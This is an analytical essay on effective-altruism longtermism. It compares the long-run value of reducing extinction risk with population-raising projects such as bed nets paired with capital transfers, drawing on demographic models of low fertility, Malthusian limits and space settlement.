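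Geruso and Spears (2023) note in *With a Whimper* that two-thirds of people live in countries with fertility below replacement, and that no country with low fertility has ever returned to a sustained rate high enough to prevent decline. They cite a projection by Raftery and Ševčíková that gives a 90% chance of global fertility staying below replacement until 2300. If the whole world settled at the American rate of 1.66 children per woman, fewer than 30 billion more people would ever be born, compared with about 120 billion so far. The published version, *Depopulation and Longtermism* (Geruso and Spears, 2025), argues that nobody should expect an automatic force to bring birth rates back up to two.

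They call depopulation a risk rather than a certainty. The record of low fertility covers only a few generations, which is little evidence for predicting the next few thousand years. In *Defusing the Depopulation Bomb*, Karpf complains that Spears and Geruso, in their book on depopulation, dismiss out of hand the possibility that future generations will want different things.

Low fertility supports Alexandrie and Eden's case against Recovery, but it also casts doubt on their baseline, because the Barro-Becker calibration assumes a constant population. At 1.66 children per woman, each generation is about a fifth smaller than the last, and the population halves in a little over three generations. The pandemic that kills half of humanity would bring this decline forward by roughly a century. Its long-run harm depends on what eventually stops the decline.

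If fertility returns to replacement at a particular date, perhaps because norms change, the population stabilises at half the size it would have had without the pandemic, and the ratio is 1. This fits the projections by Spears and colleagues on the Population Wellbeing Initiative list, in which any stable long-run population depends on when fertility starts to rise. If the decline instead stops because the population has become small, the population would bottom out at about the same level with or without the pandemic, and the long-run loss from the pandemic would be small. *Population After a Catastrophe* describes one way this could happen, in which too few people are left to sustain industry and global trade, societies return to pre-industrial conditions, and fertility rises again. Past data cannot distinguish these cases, because no large modern population has gone through either.

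*Population After a Catastrophe* predicts a partial recovery from a catastrophe that leaves one billion people. Births would rise at first as child mortality went up and contraceptives and pensions became scarce. With four surviving children per woman, the population could return to eight billion within three generations. According to the paper, this is unlikely because small-family norms are "sticky", and someone who planned on one or two children will not suddenly want five. If the survivors rebuilt industry quickly, fertility would fall again long before the population returned to its pre-catastrophe path.

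Suppose a catastrophe kills 87.5% of people and the population then levels off at 4 billion instead of 10 billion. Humanity loses 60% of its future, and dividing 60% by 87.5% gives a ratio of 0.69. That is below 1, but not far enough below to treat extinction as a separate category. The report adds that a smaller population would have less time and fewer people to solve the problem of population decline, and would be more likely to die out or end up with bad values. It concludes that avoiding near-existential catastrophes should rank alongside avoiding existential ones. For extinction risk alone to raise the ratio in this example to 1, the lower population would have to cut the expected length of humanity's future by more than two-thirds, which is a large effect to assume.

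### Selection for large families

All of this evidence covers a few centuries at most, but longtermists care about much longer periods. Habryka, who leads the LessWrong 2.0 project, raised this problem in a forum comment on the working paper, arguing that genes and cultures that favour large families should spread over hundreds of generations. A population would then stay far below what its resources could support only if something actively prevented people from having children. Habryka sees little reason to take the other two models seriously on a scale of 100,000 years or more.

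Selection can change a population quickly if children reliably take after their parents. If 1% of people belong to a group that grows by half each generation, while the rest of the population shrinks by a fifth, the group becomes a majority in eight generations.

Alexandrie, speaking for himself and not for Eden, replied that children may not take after their parents reliably enough. He drew on work by Arenberg and colleagues, who point out that a group can have more children than its neighbours and still too few to replace itself. They argue that fertility has historically tended towards replacement level or below even in high-fertility groups. In their model, the population can shrink in the long run even if fertility is strongly heritable and one group starts out above replacement.

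This shows only that selection for large families could fail, not that it will. There are 4,000 generations in 100,000 years, and selection would succeed if just one group kept having large families permanently.

Alexandrie also questions whether humanity will survive that long. If the risk of extinction is 1% per century, the chance of surviving for 100,000 years is only 0.004%, so the effects of selection by then hardly matter. But Habryka's mechanism may need only two hundred generations, or about 5,000 years, and at the same level of risk humanity has a 60% chance of lasting that long.

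The reply also treats the level of risk as known. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the risk stays at 1% per century and a 1% chance that it falls almost to zero and humanity lasts a million years. The unlikely case then contributes about half of the expected future, and nearly all of that half comes after thousands of generations of selection.

Artificial intelligence could bring resource limits back much sooner. Alexandrie and Eden mention that machine labour and capital might grow rapidly until energy or land runs short, in which case population shocks would again have only temporary effects. *Population After a Catastrophe* suggests that the Malthusian model might also apply to digital people, whose numbers could be limited by energy or computing power. Neither of Alexandrie's replies to Habryka addresses this possibility, since it doesn't depend on a slow change in human fertility.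 It does require either that humans have more children when resources are plentiful or that the lives of digital minds count as good.

Nobody knows which model will hold, so a donor has to average over them. A simple average gives each model a one-third chance and assumes that all three futures are equally large. For the pandemic that kills half of humanity, the ratio is about 0 in the Malthusian model, 1 in the social determinants model, and at most 2 in the Barro-Becker model. The average is at most 1, and reaches 1 only if amplification is as strong as possible. For the war that also destroys half the capital but spares the land, the average is about 0.67. Uncertainty about the models therefore favours preventing extinction, but only modestly. A donor who found preventing the war 1.5 times as neglected as preventing extinction would have no reason to prefer either.

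## Whether other spending can match extinction risk reduction

A donor needs a specific project to fund, not just a long-term value ratio, so Alexandrie and Eden design a project and estimate its cost. It combines malaria bed nets with a transfer of wealth to the region that receives them. The nets save lives, and the transfer keeps capital per person unchanged. In the Barro-Becker model, the population increase then persists, for the same reason that a population loss persists after a war that destroys people and capital in equal proportion.

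GiveWell, a charity evaluator, estimates that bed nets save a life for about $5,000. To estimate the value of capital per person, Alexandrie and Eden start from world output of about $12,000 per person per year, about a third of which ($4,000) is income from capital. They assume that capital has to earn 10% a year, half to cover depreciation and half as interest, so $4,000 of income implies $40,000 of capital per person. Saving a life and providing that capital would together cost about $45,000, eight-ninths of it for the capital.

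Two conditions make the package hard to deliver. The people whose lives the nets save must receive the income from the capital, because their wealth affects how many children they have. The money must also come out of someone's consumption, because taking it from other investments would only move existing capital.

At this price, $100 saves about 0.0022 of a life, which increases a population of eight billion by a fraction of 2.75 × 10⁻¹³. If the increase is permanent, every later generation is larger by the same fraction. Multiplying that fraction by Greaves and MacAskill's 10²⁴ future lives gives 2.75 × 10¹¹ extra lives per $100, over 1,000 times their biosecurity figure and about 900,000 times their asteroid figure. Alexandrie and Eden do not compare this result with Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for artificial superintelligence, which is a trillion lives per $100, more than three times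 the package's figure.

Alexandrie and Eden call the result astonishing but do not recommend the package. They warn against taking such estimates literally and describe the package as unconventional and perhaps politically impractical. They also doubt that the Barro-Becker model will hold indefinitely, since cloning, sex selection or mind uploading could change how people reproduce. They aim to show that projects other than preventing extinction may be worth funding for their lasting effect on population.

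### How much risk a billion dollars must remove

The figure of 10²⁴ affects the size of the result but not which option is better. A billion dollars pays for about 22,000 lives and their capital, or 2.8 millionths of the world's population. If N people will live in the future, the package adds 2.8 millionths of N. Cutting the probability of extinction by p saves p × N lives in expectation. N cancels, so extinction work is better if a billion dollars cuts the probability by more than 2.8 in a million. A 20% chance of extinction in the near future would lower this threshold to 2.2 in a million, because the extra people would die with everyone else if extinction happened.

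The table converts published estimates to the same unit.

| Use of the money | Millionths per $1 billion | What is measured |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid detection (Greaves and MacAskill) | 0.000003 | Cut in extinction risk |
| Biosecurity (Greaves and MacAskill) | 0.002 | Cut in extinction risk |
| Biosecurity (Millett and Snyder-Beattie's highest) | 0.8 | Cut in extinction risk |
| Government programme (Shulman and Thornley's minimum) | 2.5 | Cut in risk of at least 5 billion deaths |
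| Bed nets with capital (Alexandrie and Eden) | 2.8 | Permanent rise in population |
| Artificial superintelligence (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10 | Cut in existential risk, broadly defined |
| Government programme (Shulman and Thornley's preferred) | 12.5 | Cut in risk of at least 5 billion deaths |

The package beats every estimate that covers extinction alone. Shulman and Thornley consider a ten-year US government programme costing under $400 billion. It includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, measures against nuclear war, and research on AI safety. They expect it to cut the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade, and think 0.5 points is a better estimate. Both figures are judgements about an unprecedented kind of event, and the programme beats the package at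 0.5 points but not at 0.1.

Many of those catastrophes would leave survivors. Shulman and Thornley use Toby Ord's estimates of a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war over the next century but only a 0.1% existential risk from it. If more than about 22% of the programme's preferred effect is a reduction in extinction risk, that part alone is better than the package.

But it would be inconsistent to count only the programme's effect on extinction. The package works because extra people lead to a permanently larger population, and on the same assumptions, a catastrophe that kills five billion of the world's eight billion people permanently removes at least five-eighths of the future population. So even if the programme had no effect on extinction, it would be worth at least 7.8 millionths per billion dollars on the preferred estimate, almost three times as much as the package. On the minimum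 estimate, it could be worth as little as 1.6 millionths. Preventing catastrophes may therefore be a better use of money than the package, but this gives extinction no special status among catastrophes.

### Is the capital worth buying?

Providing the capital makes saving each life nine times as expensive. Without it, a billion dollars spent on nets saves 200,000 people, or 25 millionths of the population. If more than a ninth of that population increase lasted, spending the money on nets alone would be better than spending it on nets and capital together.

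In the social determinants model, where norms fix family size, the whole population increase lasts. Nets alone would then do twice as much for the long-run population as Shulman and Thornley's programme would on their preferred estimate, even if every catastrophe it prevented were an extinction. Alexandrie and Eden do not make this calculation, but it follows from their assumptions. Those assumptions are demanding, since the children saved this year would have to leave proportionally more descendants for as long as humanity exists. In the Malthusian model, neither the nets nor the package has a lasting effect, because neither adds natural resources.

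### The futures behind 10²⁴

A population of eight billion with 80-year lives would produce about 10¹⁷ lives over a billion years. A constant extinction risk of 1% per century would reduce the expected total to 10¹². An expected total of 10²⁴ would therefore require space settlement or digital minds. Thorstad calculates that the same risk would reduce even the solar-system scenario from 10²⁷ lives to 10²¹, on the generous assumption that the population is at full size from the start.

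The Barro-Becker model is weakest in these futures, because stars, energy or computing power could limit the population. If so, 22,000 extra people in the 2020s would not change the eventual total. Alexandrie and Eden acknowledge in a footnote that resource-limited futures could dominate the expected value even if they are unlikely, because some of them contain the most value.

This matters because N cancels only if the package works equally well in small futures and large ones. Suppose there is a 99% chance that humanity stays on Earth, without a resource limit, and has 10¹⁷ more lives, and a 1% chance that it fills a resource-limited galaxy with 10²⁶. The expected total is still 10²⁴, but the package now raises the population only in the Earth-bound future, so $100 adds about 28,000 lives. Biosecurity protects both futures, so it still saves 200 million. The package previously had a thousandfold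 lead, but biosecurity now does about 7,000 times better.

That example is extreme, because it places almost all future lives in worlds where the package has no effect. If s is the share of expected future lives in worlds where the increase lasts, the package is worth 2.8 × s millionths per billion dollars. This exceeds Greaves and MacAskill's biosecurity figure if s is above 0.07%, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie's highest figure if s is above 29%. Present-day fertility data provide very little evidence about s. A donor can think the Malthusian model unlikely and still give it most of the weight, because futures are weighted by their number of lives and the largest futures go with that model.

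### Farmland and galaxies

If resource limits do return, populations recover from smaller catastrophes. But the long-run argument also assumes that saving lives is the cheapest way to raise the long-run population. That may no longer be true once resource limits return, and Alexandrie and Eden challenge it with two examples.

The first is farmland. If farmland limits the population, protecting 1% of it from permanent destruction keeps the population 1% higher for good, and they give this a long-term value ratio of 1. The ratio could be higher if farmland will limit the population only in the future. In that case, losing farmland now would kill few people but would still reduce the later population in proportion to the land lost.

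Permanent losses are hard to find. To match the bed-net package, a billion dollars would have to save 2.8 millionths of the world's farmland for as long as humanity exists. If damaged soil recovers within 10,000 years, protecting it affects only 1% of a million-year future. If people learn to grow most of their food without soil, farmland stops being the limit.

Space settlement is the other example. The expansion of the universe carries galaxies permanently out of reach, and each year of delay loses about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of those that humanity could otherwise settle. At that rate, one percentage point of extinction risk is as bad as 50 million years of delay. A billion dollars would have to bring settlement forward by 14,000 years to match the bed-net package in a world where it worked, or by ten years to match Greaves and MacAskill's low figure for biosecurity.

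Alexandrie and Eden point out that faster settlement could still have a ratio above 1, because it might do almost nothing for people alive today. Even a tiny long-run gain can produce a large ratio if the short-run gain is smaller still. But the ratio is unreliable if governments spend nothing on the goal. Directly comparing years of delay with extinction risk avoids this problem, and faster settlement then looks very weak. They add that earlier work generally finds faster settlement much less cost-effective than reducing extinction risk.

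Bostrom's exchange rate, over ten million years of delay per percentage point of risk, is lower because he counted a different loss. In his calculation, delay uses up part of a period of about a billion years. If that period were 10¹³ years, as in Greaves and MacAskill's Milky Way scenario, the same method would make one percentage point worth 100 billion years of delay. The calculation based on lost galaxies would still give 50 million years, because the share of galaxies lost does not depend on how long the future lasts.

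Ord's 2025 work on humanity's long-run trajectory helps to explain the difference. A pure advancement brings forward everything humanity achieves but leaves the end date unchanged. As Ord explains in *Summary thread*, a collection of chapter summaries, it is hard for pure advancements to match the value of reducing existential risk because their value does not grow with the length of the future. They can match it if value rises exponentially until the end, which he thinks unlikely over the very long run. Bostrom's delay is the reverse of a pure advancement. The benefits of reaching extra galaxies grow with the length of the future, as those of preventing extinction do, so in principle reaching them could come closer to matching extinction risk reduction. It still falls short because each year of delay avoided saves so few galaxies.

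### When one dollar reduces several risks

One project can make both large and small catastrophes less likely, so real projects differ less in value than the ratios for single catastrophes suggest. Shulman and Thornley, for example, think the pandemic measures in their programme would be worth the money even if they prevented only pandemics about as damaging as COVID-19.

Suppose the ratio is 1 for extinction and 0.2 for smaller catastrophes. For a project aimed at extinction, preventing extinction might account for 30% of the current lives it is expected to save, and preventing smaller catastrophes for the other 70%, giving an average ratio of 0.44. For a project aimed at smaller catastrophes, preventing extinction might account for only 5%, giving an average of 0.24. The first project's average is still higher, but less than twice as high, whereas the ratio for extinction is five times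 the ratio for smaller catastrophes.

The same happens if losses grow over time and the smaller catastrophes have a ratio of 1.5. The averages are then 1.35 and 1.48, so the second project's is still slightly higher. The order could reverse only if the two projects prevented different kinds of smaller catastrophe. For instance, the project aimed at extinction might mostly prevent wars that also destroy capital, while the other mostly prevents mild epidemics from which populations recover.

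The break-even test handles overlapping effects better than the ratio because it does not require a separate budget for each risk. But it requires an estimate of all of a project's effects, and few published estimates are that complete.

### Strong longtermism without a special place for extinction

A donor who prefers the bed-net package to anything that reduces extinction risk is still a longtermist. The package costs $45,000 per life saved, so it saves one-ninth as many people today as spending the same money on nets alone. The donor buys the capital to make the increase in population last, so the far future determines the choice, as Greaves and MacAskill's strong longtermism requires.

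Greaves and Tarsney (2023) note in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard case for longtermism focuses on a small set of risks. They also consider other ways to help the far future, including economic growth, space settlement, better moral values and institutions, and patient philanthropy. Alexandrie and Eden's argument would add some ordinary life-saving work to that list. If the social determinants model is right, nets alone would be a leading choice for both the near and the far future. The addition might then make little practical difference to some donors, since they could already be buying nets without ever having thought about the far future.

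A small future is a greater threat to strong longtermism, and Thorstad uses Geruso and Spears's low-fertility projection to argue that the future may well be small. With 30 billion future lives, $100 spent on the package adds about 0.008 lives, fewer than the 0.02 that nets alone save now. Greaves and MacAskill's biosecurity estimate falls to 0.000006. Near-term work then does more good than either, though the package still does more than biosecurity because a smaller future reduces the value of both in the same proportion.

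Low fertility might not last, so Thorstad also tests a far more optimistic future. He starts with a model by Christian Tarsney in which humanity spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light. Thorstad instead lets each colony grow for a thousand years before it sends settlers to the next star, about five light years away. This cuts the speed to a twentieth of Tarsney's, and the volume settled by any given date to roughly one eight-thousandth. Spending a million dollars on preventing extinction then beats spending it on global health only if the risk of extinction is below about 0.15% per century, compared with about 1.3% in Tarsney's version.

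Thorstad (2024) says in *Blog update* that his research on longtermism mainly aims to show that someone can accept much of the usual consequentialist outlook without being convinced by longtermism. His population argument supports that aim by implying that the far future as a whole is less valuable. Alexandrie and Eden's argument could persuade a longtermist to fund different projects while still considering the far future just as important.
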